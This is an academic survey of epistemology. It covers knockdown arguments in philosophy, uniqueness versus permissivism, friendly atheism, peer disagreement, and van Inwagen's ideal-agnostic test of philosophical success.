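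Van Inwagen accommodates these exceptions by limiting his claim to *substantive* theses. He counts "knowledge is justified true belief" as substantive but "knowledge is not justified true belief" as minor. Ballantyne does not see why the line should be drawn there. According to a familiar story, philosophers had accepted the first thesis since Plato, so its refutation looks like an important result. If the second thesis is also substantive, there may be knockdown arguments for substantive theses.

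One reason negative results are easier to establish is that a single counterexample refutes a claim about all knowledge. Gettier's argument therefore depends mainly on one premise, that the person in his example lacks knowledge. Someone who argues that free will is incompatible with determinism usually needs several disputed premises, and the least confidence a rational person could have in each would have to be higher than if the argument depended on only one.

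Mizrahi (2015), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, argues that a counterexample never conclusively refutes a philosophical theory, because it shows only that either the theory or some auxiliary assumption is false. A defender of the old theory of knowledge could still say that the person looking at the clock does know the time, and that our intuition about her is mistaken. Whether Gettier's argument is knockdown depends on how irrational that reply would be, not on whether someone can make it consistently.

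Ballantyne also argues that philosophers can get knockdown arguments from other subjects. Astronomers have established that the Earth rotates, so something moves, contrary to the ancient philosopher Zeno, who argued that motion is impossible. Likewise, if historians have established that the jazz pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, the world did not come into existence five minutes ago. Ballantyne concludes that van Inwagen, who accepts established facts in science and history, should accept knockdown arguments in philosophy too. These arguments are Moorean shifts, since they start from something more certain than the opposing philosophical premises.

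Keller (2015), in *On Knockdown Arguments*, replies that an argument can be knockdown in its own field but beg the question when used to support a philosophical conclusion. For example, someone who doubts that anything moves will also doubt that the Earth moves, so citing the Earth's motion begs the question against them. Tőzsér reports a related objection, that astronomy relies on perception and only philosophy can justify trusting perception. On this view, philosophy has stricter standards than science. Ballantyne answers that his conclusions would still be established by scientific standards, and that philosophers should be pleased with that.

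Keller has a good objection to using such an argument to persuade Zeno, but it does not show that Zeno's position is rational. If the evidence permits nobody to seriously doubt that the Earth rotates, it permits nobody to seriously doubt that things move. If philosophical arguments can reduce how confident a rational person must be that things move, they can do the same for the Earth's rotation. Either way, it is hard to treat the scientific claim as established and the philosophical one as open, which is what Ballantyne set out to show.

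In *Knockdown Argument in Philosophy, Model Skepticism, and Epistemic Underdetermination*, Liu (2024) says that Keller's criticism would also undermine knockdown arguments outside philosophy. Liu holds that some actual or possible being could always rationally deny one of Ballantyne's premises, so philosophers cannot know which of their arguments are knockdown. But if someone who understood an argument could rationally deny a premise on the same evidence, the argument would not be knockdown. Ballantyne had already noted that the general possibility of revising a premise rather than accepting the conclusion counts equally against arguments in science.

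Liu also objects that Lewis and van Inwagen's view, that there are no knockdown philosophical arguments, either refutes itself or is one that nobody is compelled to accept. They can readily admit that nobody is compelled to accept it. They would contradict themselves only if they claimed to have a knockdown philosophical argument for it.

### Evidence from disagreement

Ballantyne concludes that disagreement among philosophers does not show that they lack knockdown arguments for substantive theses. The argument from disagreement assumes that such arguments would produce agreement, and he recommends suspending judgement about whether they would. Philosophers may lack expertise about which substantive theses are true, and they often state their arguments unclearly, so even a knockdown argument might not produce agreement.

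That seems too quick. Disagreement is some evidence that there are no knockdown arguments, as long as it is more likely without them than with them. Ballantyne's reasons suggest that we should expect a lot of disagreement either way, which weakens this evidence but doesn't eliminate it.

Tőzsér thinks the evidence is strong. He lists unresolved disputes in nearly every branch of philosophy and cites surveys by David Bourget and Chalmers that found no consensus on most major questions. He admits that a few philosophers might have compelling arguments that the rest cannot appreciate. But philosophers who disagree seem to understand one another's arguments well and to be good at finding weaknesses in them. When mathematicians reject a supposed proof, we suspect it does not work, and he thinks we should suspect the same of philosophical arguments. He concludes that philosophers have no compelling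 justification for any substantive, positive thesis, though some of their beliefs may be true.

Tőzsér thinks that philosophers have learned some things. They agree that some theories are false, and they know more about which claims can be true together. For example, philosophers used to think that three tempting claims were inconsistent: conscious experiences are not physical events, they cause physical events, and every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. They now know that all three could be true if our actions had both a sufficient mental cause and a sufficient physical one. We would expect this kind of progress if arguments usually reveal conflicts between claims without settling which claim to reject.

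Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic. He argues that philosophers have solved Descartes's version of the mind-body problem, because Descartes identified matter with extension in space and we now know that this was a mistake. Tőzsér answers that we can refute Descartes's argument without learning how the mind is related to the body. One contributor to Syndicate's symposium objects that Tőzsér has not shown that philosophers will always be limited to their present methods. Tőzsér replies in the book that better future methods cannot justify what philosophers believe now.

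Lasting disagreement is a good reason to doubt that any well-known argument for a substantive philosophical thesis compels belief. It is a weaker reason to doubt that such arguments ever make denial irrational, because some philosophers who say they reject a thesis may only think it unlikely, and so be suspending judgement rather than denying it.

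## Whether the same evidence can permit both belief and denial

After reading the same arguments, one philosopher may believe a thesis and another may deny it. Defenders of uniqueness think at least one of them must be irrational, while permissivists think both may be rational. If uniqueness is true, an argument that shows belief is reasonable also shows that denial is not. Someone who gives such an argument therefore cannot tell how much she has proved until she takes a side in this dispute.

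Feldman introduced the name "uniqueness" in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* for the thesis that a body of evidence justifies at most one of several competing claims, and at most one attitude toward any particular claim.

### How uniqueness ties the goals together

Suppose a speaker shows that it is rational to believe p on evidence E.

1. By uniqueness, at most one attitude to p is rational on E.
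2. Believing p is rational on E.
3. So neither denying p nor suspending judgement on p is rational on E.

If a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to a claim, then someone who shows that her belief is reasonable has also shown that nobody with her evidence can rationally deny the claim or suspend judgement. But showing that denial is irrational doesn't show that belief is reasonable, because the one rational attitude may be to suspend judgement, as it is for the claim that the number of stars in our galaxy is even.

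If uniqueness is true, the range of permitted credences is a single number, c. Belief is rational only if c is at least t. Since t is more than one half, c is then above 1 − t, and denial is irrational. In the hospital case, careful doctors could start with any credence from 0.1 to 0.5, so after one positive test one of them could believe that the patient was infected while another suspended judgement. If 0.3 were the only rational starting point, one positive result would raise a doctor's credence to about 0.79, and two would raise it to about 0.97. Every rational doctor would then suspend judgement after the first test and believe after the second.

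The goals can also coincide when the range of permitted credences is wider. A range from 0.92 to 0.99 permits many credences but only one attitude, belief. Chisholm's axioms rule out extreme permissivism, the view that some evidence permits both belief and denial.

| View | Can the same evidence permit belief and suspended judgement? | Can it permit belief and denial? | If belief is reasonable, what must be irrational? |
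|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | no | no | denial and suspended judgement |
| Permissivism without the extreme cases | yes | no | denial |
| Extreme permissivism | yes | yes | neither |

So a speaker can show that a view is reasonable and leave its denial equally reasonable only if extreme permissivism is true.

### The case for uniqueness

Feldman imagines a detective who has strong evidence against Lefty and equally strong evidence against Righty, and who knows that only one of them is guilty. Feldman thinks she should suspend judgement rather than choose a suspect, because the evidence against each man is evidence that the other is innocent. If she believed that Lefty did it, she would have to infer that Righty did not, and she could hardly still think it reasonable to believe that Righty did.

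Feldman is surely right that the detective should suspend judgement, but a permissivist can agree. Permissivists claim only that some evidence permits more than one attitude, and suspending judgement looks most clearly right when the evidence is evenly balanced, as the detective's is.

Roger White's best-known argument is more general. He imagines a juror who knows that the evidence permits her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She could study the file or take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. If both beliefs are rational on the evidence, White argues, the pill seems to be as good a way of reaching the truth as reasoning. But settling the matter with a pill would plainly be irrational, so he concludes that the evidence cannot permit both beliefs.

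White also relies on the idea that evidential support is objective. In *Extreme Permissivism Revisited*, Tokhadze (2022) states this as the principle that if evidence makes it rational for one person to believe a hypothesis, it makes it rational for everyone. If one juror could rationally believe the defendant guilty and another could rationally believe him innocent on the same evidence, both beliefs would be rational for each juror, and the evidence would support contradictory verdicts. In *On “Epistemic Permissiveness”*, Brueckner and Bundy (2012) reconstruct White's arguments and conclude that they fail. Like White, Tokhadze rejects extreme permissivism, but he offers a new argument meant to improve on White's.

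Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, raises a problem about the ends of a permitted range. Suppose the evidence permits credences from 0.3 to 0.95, but nobody can tell exactly where the range ends. Someone whose credence is 0.95 cannot be sure that it is rational, though she can be sure that 0.9 would be. Schultheis argues that it is then irrational for her to keep her credence at 0.95, which contradicts the assumption that the evidence permits it. A permissivist might answer that moving to 0.9 would protect her from a charge of irrationality only by giving her a credence she considers less accurate. The strength of this answer depends on how much weight a person should give to doubts about her own rationality.

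### The case for permissivism

Some permissivists appeal to differences in what people value. Thomas Kelly takes up William James's point that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these aims can conflict. Suppose a true belief scores 1 point, suspended judgement scores 0, and a false belief scores −2 for one person and −9 for another. Both have a credence of 0.8 in p. The first person expects to score 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4, by believing p, so she should believe it. The more cautious person expects to score 0.8 − 1.8, or −1, by believing p, so she should suspend judgement.

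This is a plausible case for permitting both belief and suspended judgement, but it doesn't extend to denial. At a credence of 0.8, denying p has a lower expected score than believing it, however heavily errors are penalised. If people differ only in how they value truth and error, showing that belief is reasonable also shows that denial is irrational.

Pouivet (2015), in *Atheists and Believers*, quotes a different example from van Inwagen. It is extremely improbable that a meteorite will destroy New York at 11:23 p.m. on 12 August 2073. Van Inwagen thinks that someone who knows this, but neither accepts nor denies that it will happen, violates no norm of rationality. Here too, the evidence permits suspending judgement as well as one of the other attitudes, but it does not permit both belief and denial.

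Permissivists usually argue that belief and denial can both be rational because people may differ in their epistemic standards, which are their ways of moving from evidence to credences. Suppose that one of two theories must be true, and that the data are five times as likely on the complicated theory as on the simple one. A scientist who gives great weight to simplicity might start with odds of 50 to 1 in favour of the simple theory. The data reduce these odds to 10 to 1, a credence of about 0.91. Her colleague starts with odds of 1 to 2 and ends with 1 to 10, a credence of about 0.09. If belief requires a credence of at least 0.9, she believes the simple theory and he denies it. Both followed Bayes' rule, so if either is irrational, the reason must be their starting odds.

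In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) appeals to a person's own standards for weighing evidence to answer the worry that permitted beliefs are arbitrary. A juror trusts her standards to lead her to the truth more often than a pill that is equally likely to make her believe the defendant guilty or innocent. If her standards give her a credence of 0.92 that he is guilty, then by her own estimate a belief in his guilt has a 92% chance of being true, while a belief produced by the pill has only a 50% chance. She therefore has a reason to weigh the evidence rather than take the pill, even if someone with other standards could rationally acquit. Schoenfield argues that permissivism also removes some of the worries people have when they learn that they would have different beliefs if they had gone to a different school or grown up in a different community.

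The juror still has to explain why she trusts her standards more than others that she admits are just as rational. If her only reason comes from those standards, the other juror can defend his in the same way. In *Permissivism and the arbitrariness objection*, Simpson thinks that Schoenfield's reply fails but that a different appeal to standards can do better.

Feldman makes the same point about worldviews and other starting points. He thinks that once two people have discussed their starting points openly, each needs a reason to prefer her own. He compares them to travellers at a fork that does not appear on their map. They have to choose a road and may reasonably choose different ones, but neither should believe that hers is the right one. *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality* (2013) objects that people with different starting points will typically disagree about what the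 evidence is and how to weigh it, so it is unrealistic to suppose that they could share all of it.

Feldman's demand for reasons seems right when a starting point is an ordinary opinion that people can check, such as one about whether embezzlement or an affair is a better sign of a suspect's guilt. The demand is harder to meet for very general standards. Any reason the scientist has to value simplicity may already depend on a view about which theories are likely to be true. If people had to suspend judgement whenever they lacked an independent reason for a starting point, they could believe very little.

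*Plausible Permissivism* reviews the main motives for uniqueness, including worries about arbitrariness and the hope of consensus, and finds that each either rests on a misunderstanding of permissivism or begs the question. *Uniqueness, Evidence, and Rationality* argues that uniqueness also commits its defenders to a highly controversial claim about what determines which attitude is rational. If people with the same evidence must always respond alike, their aims and standards can make no difference to what is rational for them to believe.

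Schoenfield, in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, suggests that on some views the disagreement is close to merely verbal. One philosopher might call both scientists rational because each reasons well by her own standards, and another might call one of them irrational because her standards are not the best ones, even though the two philosophers agree about everything else. In that case, someone who calls denial irrational should say whether she means that her opponents have broken their own standards or that they have the wrong ones.

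### Friendly atheism

Rowe held that suffering makes it rational to be an atheist, but he also believed that some theists are justified in believing in God. Martin (1996) explains in *Friendly Atheism* that Rowe distinguished this position, *friendly* atheism, from two others. An *unfriendly* atheist believes that nobody is justified in believing in God, and an *indifferent* atheist has no opinion about whether theists are justified.

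Rowe supports this view with the example of a plane that crashes at sea on its way to Hawaii. After a day's search finds no survivors, a passenger's friends rationally believe that he is dead. The passenger, still alive in the water, can accept that their belief is reasonable while being certain that it is false. Rowe thinks that a theist in the eleventh or thirteenth century could similarly have been justified by the evidence of the time, and that a modern theist can be justified if he could not reasonably be expected to know the grounds for atheism.

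The story is compatible with uniqueness because the passenger and his friends have different evidence. His evidence permits only the belief that he is alive, while theirs may permit only the belief that he is dead. If he could radio them, they would have to change their minds.

Rowe recognised that friendly atheism looks paradoxical when the theist knows everything the atheist knows. He suggested that even then the atheist might have some reason to think the theist's grounds are weaker than she justifiably believes. In his example, he adds up a long list of numbers three times, gets the same total each time, and tells you so. You use a calculator twice and get a different total. He knows the calculator is damaged, but you have no reason to suspect it. You have all his evidence for his total, yet he can reasonably think you are justified in rejecting that total.

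Martin replies that the person with the calculator lacks crucial information, and that Rowe could end the disagreement by revealing it. Atheists, by contrast, have published their criticisms of the arguments for God. Because these criticisms are so widely accessible, Martin thinks theists who ignore them are not justified. He concludes that Rowe's position is implausible and perhaps incoherent.

Martin is right about the calculator. You have all of Rowe's evidence for his total but not his evidence against yours, so this is another case of unequal evidence. His second point is weaker. Someone who has never opened a book she could easily have read may be at fault for not investigating, but her belief may still fit the evidence she has. Many theists have also read the criticisms and do not find them convincing. To show that these theists are irrational, Martin has to show that they weigh the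 arguments badly.

Martin's own book on atheism raises the same issue. According to Oppy's retrospective, *Atheism*, Martin wanted to show both that atheism is rational and that belief in God is not. If uniqueness is true, the second claim follows from the first for anyone who shares the atheist's evidence, but if extreme permissivism is true, it needs a separate argument. Martin deliberately offered no extended theory of rationality, so he left open how much more he had to prove to establish the second claim.

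If an atheist and a theist share all their evidence, Rowe's friendly atheism, which holds that both can be rational, requires extreme permissivism. If a credence of at least 0.9 counts as belief, the same evidence must permit credences in God's existence as low as 0.1 and as high as 0.9. A more moderate permissivism would allow Rowe to consider agnostics rational, but not theists.

Johnson (2003), in *From Friendly Atheism to Friendly Natural Theology*, defends friendliness in this situation. He treats theism and naturalism as rival explanations of the same facts, which include suffering, the laws of nature and reports of religious experience. He expects people to disagree about the best explanation when the candidates are about equally plausible, when people have too little data, when someone reasons badly, or when the subject requires expertise they lack. His example is a car that won't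 start, where the cause might be the battery, a fuse or the ignition switch.

This explains why intelligent people disagree, but it does less to show that they are all rational. It is reasonable to check a car's battery first, but nobody should believe the battery is to blame before anyone has tried the headlights or looked in the fuse box. If a person has reasoned badly or does not understand the data, her disagreement with a competent judge does not show that the evidence permits both opinions.

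Pouivet finds Rowe's kind of friendliness condescending. He compares Rowe's atheist to a teacher who sees that a student can do no better, or to parents who let a child keep believing in Santa Claus. He contrasts this with the friendly theism of John Greco, who thinks belief in God can be rational for some people and disbelief rational for others without anyone making a mistake. On Greco's account, we come to know about God much as we do about other people, through experience and testimony, and two people can easily know different things about a third. Greco's view is more respectful than Rowe's, but it again explains how the disagreement can be reasonable by supposing that the two sides have different evidence.

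### What happens when equals disagree

Greco's theist might say that her experience justifies her belief even though she cannot share the experience. Feldman answers with a case in which two people with equally good eyesight look out of a window at a university quad. One seems to see the dean, and the other sees nobody. Each has private evidence, and each is reasonable at first. But evidence that someone else has evidence for a claim is itself evidence for that claim. Once the two have told each other what they saw, Feldman thinks both should suspend judgement, because neither has any reason to suppose that the other's eyes are at fault.

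Philosophers call people *epistemic peers* if they are about equally intelligent, well informed and good at reasoning. *Conciliatory* views require a person to move towards a peer who disagrees with her, while *steadfast* views sometimes allow her to keep her original opinion. On the equal weight view, the best-known conciliatory view, she should give her peer's opinion as much weight as her own. If this means averaging credences, a theist with a credence of 0.95 that God exists and an atheist with a credence of 0.05 both move to 0.5 and suspend judgement, but two doctors with credences of 0.92 and 0.94 in a diagnosis can go on believing it.

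Feldman's conclusion is conciliatory, at least for some hard questions. He describes himself as a fairly complacent atheist and admits that his argument threatens his atheism. To keep it, he says, he would have to be justified in explaining religious belief away, for instance as the product of a psychological need, and he does not think he can make that judgement with any confidence. Rowe would need an explanation of this kind as the counterpart to the damaged calculator.

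But Feldman does not think that every disagreement calls for suspended judgement. If two people examine the evidence for astrology and one comes away convinced, he says, she has made a mistake. He admits that it is hard to say exactly what separates this case from serious disputes about religion or politics, and suggests that the evidence in those disputes may be modest.

Kelly objects that equal weight can make people's opinions count for too much and the original evidence for too little. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of only 0.2, but two peers misjudge it and arrive at 0.6 and 0.8. If they average their credences, both end up at 0.7, and it is strange to think that comparing two mistakes has made 0.7 reasonable. This is a good objection to treating the average as all that matters, but it does not show that someone who has judged the evidence correctly can ignore her peer, because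 she may have no way of telling that she got it right.

Permissivism gives her a better reason to hold firm. If a peer rationally reached a different conclusion because his standards differ, his disagreement need not suggest that she made a mistake. But she would have to know that he has different standards and hasn't just misread the evidence, which is often hard to tell in a complicated dispute. *Epistemic permissiveness and the problem of philosophical disagreement* points out that when philosophers disagree on shared evidence, it is unappealing to accuse oneself, one's opponents or both of irrationality. Extreme permissivism could make such accusations unnecessary, but a milder kind that allows only slight differences in confidence could not, because philosophers believe and deny the same theses.

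Some people avoid the problem by denying that their opponents are peers. Pouivet says this about believers and atheists, because he thinks faith depends on a gift of grace and no one can fully understand religious claims without it. An atheist who thinks believers are blinded by their upbringing can say something similar. Feldman replies that such a claim needs evidence like any other, and that if the evidence does show which side judges better, both sides should defer to it. The conciliatory view seems to oblige its own defenders to suspend judgement about whether it is true, since capable philosophers reject it.

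If the conciliatory view is right, a speaker who disagrees with well-informed and equally capable opponents can show that it is irrational for them to deny her conclusion just by pointing out the disagreement, but they can use the same fact to show that it is irrational for her to believe it.

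## Who has to be convinced, and by what standard of evidence

An argument that leaves capable opponents unmoved may still succeed if its author was addressing someone else. The doctor may want to convince the colleague who wrote "no infection", or a consultant who has just opened the file and has no opinion. She also has to know how strong her case must be before her listener ought to accept it. Van Inwagen, whose account of philosophical success is the most discussed, says a lot about the audience but little about how strong the case must be.

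### Van Inwagen's three tests

Van Inwagen considers three tests for a successful argument, each with a different audience. An argument passes the first if it would convince every sane and rational person, as a knockdown argument should. Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, recall Robert Nozick's remark that when he was young he wanted arguments that would kill anyone who understood the premises and rejected the conclusion. To pass the second test, an argument has to convert an ideal opponent, and to pass the third, an audience of ideal agnostics.

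For the third test, van Inwagen imagines a debate under ideal conditions, with unlimited time. The debaters and their listeners are as intelligent, patient and honest as anyone could be. The listeners are agnostic about the claim p but would like to know whether it is true. An argument for p succeeds if a debater could use it to convince them of p despite the best efforts of an equally able opponent. Van Inwagen (2005), in *The Problem of Evil*, stages such a debate between characters called Atheist and Theist, who care only whether the agnostics will accept a premise, not whether their opponent will.

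He rejects the first two tests as too demanding because he doubts that any argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could convert a determined opponent, however rational. Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, agrees that the tests are too demanding. People can do philosophy well without trying to convince everybody or win over an ideal opponent, so they have not failed at philosophy if they do neither.

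The agnostics are neutral about p but have other beliefs. According to Hu's *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?*, van Inwagen draws them from our own time and culture, so they share our common beliefs. An argument that space is infinite might have convinced eighteenth-century agnostics but might fail today, because today's agnostics would know that many scientists think space may be finite. Since some common beliefs are false, a successful argument can have a false conclusion.

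It is easier to convince a neutral audience than to convince every rational person. Suppose that an argument offers evidence that is nine times as likely if p is true as if p is false, and that belief requires a credence of at least 0.9. The evidence moves a neutral listener from 0.5 to 0.9, so she now believes p. It moves someone who started at 0.1 only to 0.5. If both starting points were rational, the argument passes van Inwagen's test, but someone who understands it may still rationally suspend judgement.

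Van Inwagen nevertheless thinks that no well-known argument for a substantive philosophical thesis passes this test. Nobody has held an ideal debate, but he thinks philosophers have come close enough. If one of their arguments could convert ideal agnostics, its conclusion would very probably have wider support among philosophers than any substantive thesis actually has. *Individualised Philosophical Success* (2021) points out that such reasoning assumes that people publicly recognise successful arguments as successful, an assumption philosophers often leave unstated.

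Most philosophers who assess these arguments already have a view, and van Inwagen does not fault an argument for failing to move committed opponents. Hanna cites Bourget and Chalmers's 2009 survey, in which 72.8% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism, and 72.3% of specialists in the philosophy of religion towards theism. Specialists know the arguments better, but theists may also be more likely to take up the subject. We cannot infer from either figure how a neutral audience would respond.

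But most philosophers were agnostic about most philosophical theses before they heard the arguments, as Alexander observes in *Three Consequences of van Inwagen's Account of Philosophical Success*. If an argument reliably converted neutral people, its conclusion should have gained support with each new generation of students. So the lack of agreement does count against well-known arguments, though less than it would if every philosopher had been neutral before hearing them.

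### Objections to the ideal agnostics

Kelly and McGrath (2017), in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, reject both van Inwagen's test and his inference from disagreement. They think that an obviously valid argument from generally known premises to a substantive philosophical conclusion would be a perfect example of success. But van Inwagen's test seems to count it as a failure. Their reasoning, which Hu sets out in more detail, runs roughly as follows:

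1. Ideally rational people believe whatever follows from what they know.
2. They know whatever is generally known, including the premises of this argument.
3. So they believe its conclusion before anyone presents the argument.
4. So nobody can be an ideal agnostic about the conclusion.
5. So the argument cannot convert ideal agnostics.

Hu rejects the first step because someone can know two things without ever considering them together. Many people know that flowers are the reproductive structures of plants and that mourners send flowers to graves, but few have concluded that mourners send reproductive structures to graves. An ideal agnostic might need an argument to make her consider the two facts together, though she would then see the conclusion immediately.

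Kelly and McGrath doubt that this helps when an argument has only a few premises. An agnostic with unlimited time and patience could work through everything she knows, two or three claims at a time, and would find the conclusion herself. Hu answers that van Inwagen can give his agnostics unlimited time only from the start of the debate. There is some basis for this restriction, since someone who knew just 1,000 things would have about 166 million sets of three to check, and real people know far more. We can reasonably call a person fully rational even if she has not checked them all.

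Fischer and Tognazzini like the idea of a neutral audience but think van Inwagen's test is too strict. He rejected the first two tests because no philosophical argument could pass them, then adopted a third that he thinks none passes either. Fischer and Tognazzini suggest that an argument might succeed by making the agnostic more inclined to accept its conclusion, perhaps by some minimum amount. Van Inwagen was willing to count an argument for atheism as successful if it left neutral agnostics thinking God's existence very improbable, but that is still a large change. An argument that lowered their credence in God's existence from 0.5 to 0.4 would fail his revised test but might pass Fischer and Tognazzini's.

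If any increase is enough, an argument succeeds whenever it is what Swinburne calls a correct C-inductive argument, and few arguments that philosophers take seriously would fail. Requiring a minimum increase helps, but Fischer and Tognazzini point out that some disputed claims are very probable to begin with, so even a weak argument might greatly affect a listener who started from an artificial neutrality. They suggest that the listener's initial leaning should match the claim's objective probability. People who disagree about that probability will then also disagree about which arguments succeed.

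Alexander thinks that van Inwagen's pessimism has unwelcome consequences. If ideal agnostics would stay agnostic after every philosophical debate, and we ought to respond as they would, then anyone who starts out agnostic about a philosophical thesis should remain so forever. The debaters have a problem too. In one of van Inwagen's examples, Norma, who denies that there are abstract objects, debates Ronald, who accepts them. If Norma's arguments are too weak to convince the neutral listeners, it is hard to see why they should convince her.

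A permissivist can answer that Norma may rationally weigh the same arguments differently from her listeners. But a defender of uniqueness has to say that if the listeners have all of Norma's evidence and are right to suspend judgement, she ought to suspend judgement too.

Alexander also complains that the test makes the argument from evil too easy to defeat. A theist only has to show agnostics that, for all they know, some premise is false, so she could remind them that, for all they know, the ontological argument is sound. This complaint is less convincing, because an agnostic who understands Plantinga's ontological argument must give its possibility premise the same credence as God's existence. If suffering makes the agnostic doubt that God exists, it makes her doubt the premise too, so the theist still has to offer some reason why God might permit suffering.

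### Persuading all reasonable people and proving something to one person

Oppy's standard is higher than van Inwagen's, because he thinks an argument should also move reasonable people who reject its conclusion. *Are Cosmological Arguments Good Arguments?* discusses his position at length. Oppy holds that the purpose of arguments is to bring about reasonable changes of belief. The most successful ones would persuade, or ought to persuade, every reasonable person, and those that ought to persuade only some are less successful. He adds that a speaker who has to support a premise with a further argument has tacitly conceded that her original argument failed.

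Oppy thinks that reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and that neither theists nor atheists need give up their beliefs merely because they cannot answer some of their critics' questions. So when he denies that any argument for God's existence is successful, he means that reasonable people can consider all the arguments for God's existence and remain unconvinced. He does not conclude that people without successful arguments are unreasonable, so belief in God may still be reasonable.

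*Are Cosmological Arguments Good Arguments?* objects that hardly any argument on a controversial subject could meet Oppy's standard. If an opponent rejects a premise, the argument fails. If he accepts all the premises, he should already have accepted the conclusion, so the argument merely reveals his oversight. But revealing an oversight is a good way to change someone's mind. People often need an argument to connect things they already know, as Hu's example of the flowers shows.

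The objection is stronger against Oppy's claim about supporting arguments. If the colleague doubts the blood test's error rate and the doctor shows him the laboratory's records, she has completed her original argument, and it seems odd to say that she has abandoned it.

The philosopher George Mavrodes thought that when we ask whether an argument proves its conclusion, we should also ask to whom. In *Belief in God* (1970), he calls an argument *cogent* for a person if it is sound (valid with true premises) and she knows that it is sound. It is *convincing* for her if she also knows each premise without having to infer it from the conclusion. An argument can therefore prove something to one person but not to another who does not know that one of its premises is true.

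Feldman's 1994 definition, which Hu quotes, is also relative to a person. An argument is good for someone if she is justified in believing all its premises together and in believing that they properly support the conclusion, and if nothing defeats the argument for her. Unlike Mavrodes, Feldman does not require the premises to be true.

Hu finds such definitions counterintuitive. They imply that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a success for some mathematicians and a failure for a group of politicians. They might also encourage people to dismiss arguments they have not tried hard enough to understand. Most politicians do have to take the mathematicians' word for the theorem, but only because they cannot follow the proof, not because the proof is flawed.

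Siegel (2023), in *Arguing with Arguments*, accepts that we can judge arguments in several ways, including by whether they persuade people, but gives priority to how far the premises make it rational to believe the conclusion. Someone who says "That's a good argument. It sure persuaded me!" is describing her own reaction. Whether a view is reasonable, more reasonable than its rivals or irrational to deny depends on how well the premises support it. Van Inwagen's imaginary audience is meant to measure that support. A real audience matters when the speaker also wants to change someone's mind.

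### Audiences that grant almost nothing

Some listeners will not accept any premise that a speaker could use. A sceptic about the external world may ask the doctor how she knows that she has hands, and refuse to let her rely on sight or touch until she has shown that they can be trusted. In *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (2000), James Pryor distinguishes two projects she might attempt. The *ambitious* project is to refute the sceptic using only premises that he allows. The *modest* project is to establish to our own satisfaction that we can know or justifiably believe that we have hands, and other things of that kind. Pryor thinks the ambitious project has poor prospects and pursues the modest one.

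The modest project still requires an answer to the sceptic's argument, because his premises may seem plausible to us too. For instance, he may say that we cannot learn by looking that we have hands unless we have independent reason to think we are not dreaming. Pryor denies this, holding that someone is justified in believing she has hands if it looks to her as if she does and she has no reason to distrust her eyes. The sceptic will not accept Pryor's view, but the modest project does not require him to.

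The doctor may be unable to convince a colleague who distrusts all laboratory tests that the patient is infected. Her own belief may still be justified, since she may have good evidence that the tests work. But to complete the modest project, she needs evidence that supports the premises she relies on, not just a feeling of satisfaction. Otherwise a member of the Flat Earth Society could complete it by deciding that the photographs from space are fake.

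Van Inwagen's agnostics are much less demanding than the sceptic. They come from our own culture and would let the doctor assume that her patient exists. So an argument can pass van Inwagen's test without refuting scepticism.

### Begging the question

An argument begs the question against a listener if it relies on a premise that he has no reason to accept unless he already accepts the conclusion. Such an argument can still be sound. For example, "She has an infection, therefore she has an infection" is valid, and it is also sound if she has one.

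One of Mavrodes's examples is the argument that either nothing exists or God exists, that something exists, and that God therefore exists. If God exists, both premises are true, and a theist might know that they are. But if she knows the first premise only because she knows that God exists, the argument is cogent for her but not convincing.

An argument can beg the question against one person and not another. Suppose a doctor argues that a patient has an infection because the patient has a pattern of fever that only infections cause. A consultant accepts that only infections cause this pattern, because she learned it from a reliable textbook. A colleague rejects that premise because he thinks this patient has the pattern without an infection. The argument begs the question against the colleague but gives the consultant a reason to believe the diagnosis.

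Pryor makes a similar point about G. E. Moore, who held up his hands and concluded that there is an external world. In *What's Wrong with Moore's Argument?* (2004), Pryor says that this reasoning can't rationally persuade someone who already doubts it, because those doubts also stop him from trusting what he sees. But for someone without such doubts, seeing Moore's hands can justify the belief that there is an external world.

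Fischer and Tognazzini think philosophers raise the charge too often. Their example is incompatibilism, which in this debate is the view that nobody could be morally responsible if determinism were true. When someone argues against it, people often reply that an incompatibilist would reject one of the premises. If that reply were always fair, nobody could use a premise that a committed opponent would refuse, and the debate could hardly progress.

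In van Inwagen's debate, the reply would be pointless. Hanna explains that if the agnostics might accept a premise, the opponent has to give them a reason to doubt it. The colleague could answer the doctor's argument by showing the consultant another patient who had the same pattern of fever but no infection.

### How strong the support has to be

Even an ideal agnostic has to decide how much doubt is compatible with belief. Hanna criticises van Inwagen for not saying what standard of evidence his agnostics should use. Van Inwagen compares them to a criminal jury and says an opponent would try to show that some premise is not established beyond a reasonable doubt. But he defends his own claims about free will by saying that no one knows them to be false, probably false, or unreasonable to believe, which suggests several standards at once. He does not ask for certainty, remarking that no lawyer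 would try to raise doubts by suggesting that the defendant might have an identical twin whose records had all been lost.

The agnostics' motives don't settle Hanna's question either, which is how good their reason for accepting a side has to be. In a passage that the textbook *Inferring and Explaining* quotes, they very much want to end up accepting one side or the other. In van Inwagen's 2005 debate, they also want their belief to be correct and to have good reason to think it is. Otherwise, they intend to remain agnostic.

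Hanna takes three standards from the law:

- *Preponderance of the evidence*: the argument establishes that its conclusion is more likely true than not.
- *Clear and convincing evidence*: the argument establishes that its conclusion is substantially more likely true than not.
- *Beyond a reasonable doubt*: a reasonable person could not reasonably doubt the conclusion, given the evidence presented.

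Hanna thinks the comparison with a jury is misleading, although it makes the highest standard of evidence seem natural. A jury has to decide whether to hold someone criminally liable as well as what to believe, whereas the agnostics only have to decide what to believe.

On Hanna's own criterion, an argument succeeds if a sufficient share of the ideal listeners would judge that it meets the appropriate standard. That standard is the weakest one that would let the argument give people knowledge of its conclusion if the conclusion were true. Hanna is undecided between the two lower standards and suspects that most philosophers would choose something like clear and convincing evidence.

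Hanna offers two reasons for avoiding very high standards. First, a standard is too demanding if no argument for a substantive philosophical thesis can meet it and weaker standards are available. Second, high standards tend to be self-defeating. An argument that philosophers must prove their conclusions beyond a reasonable doubt will almost certainly leave room for reasonable doubt, so it will fail its own standard.

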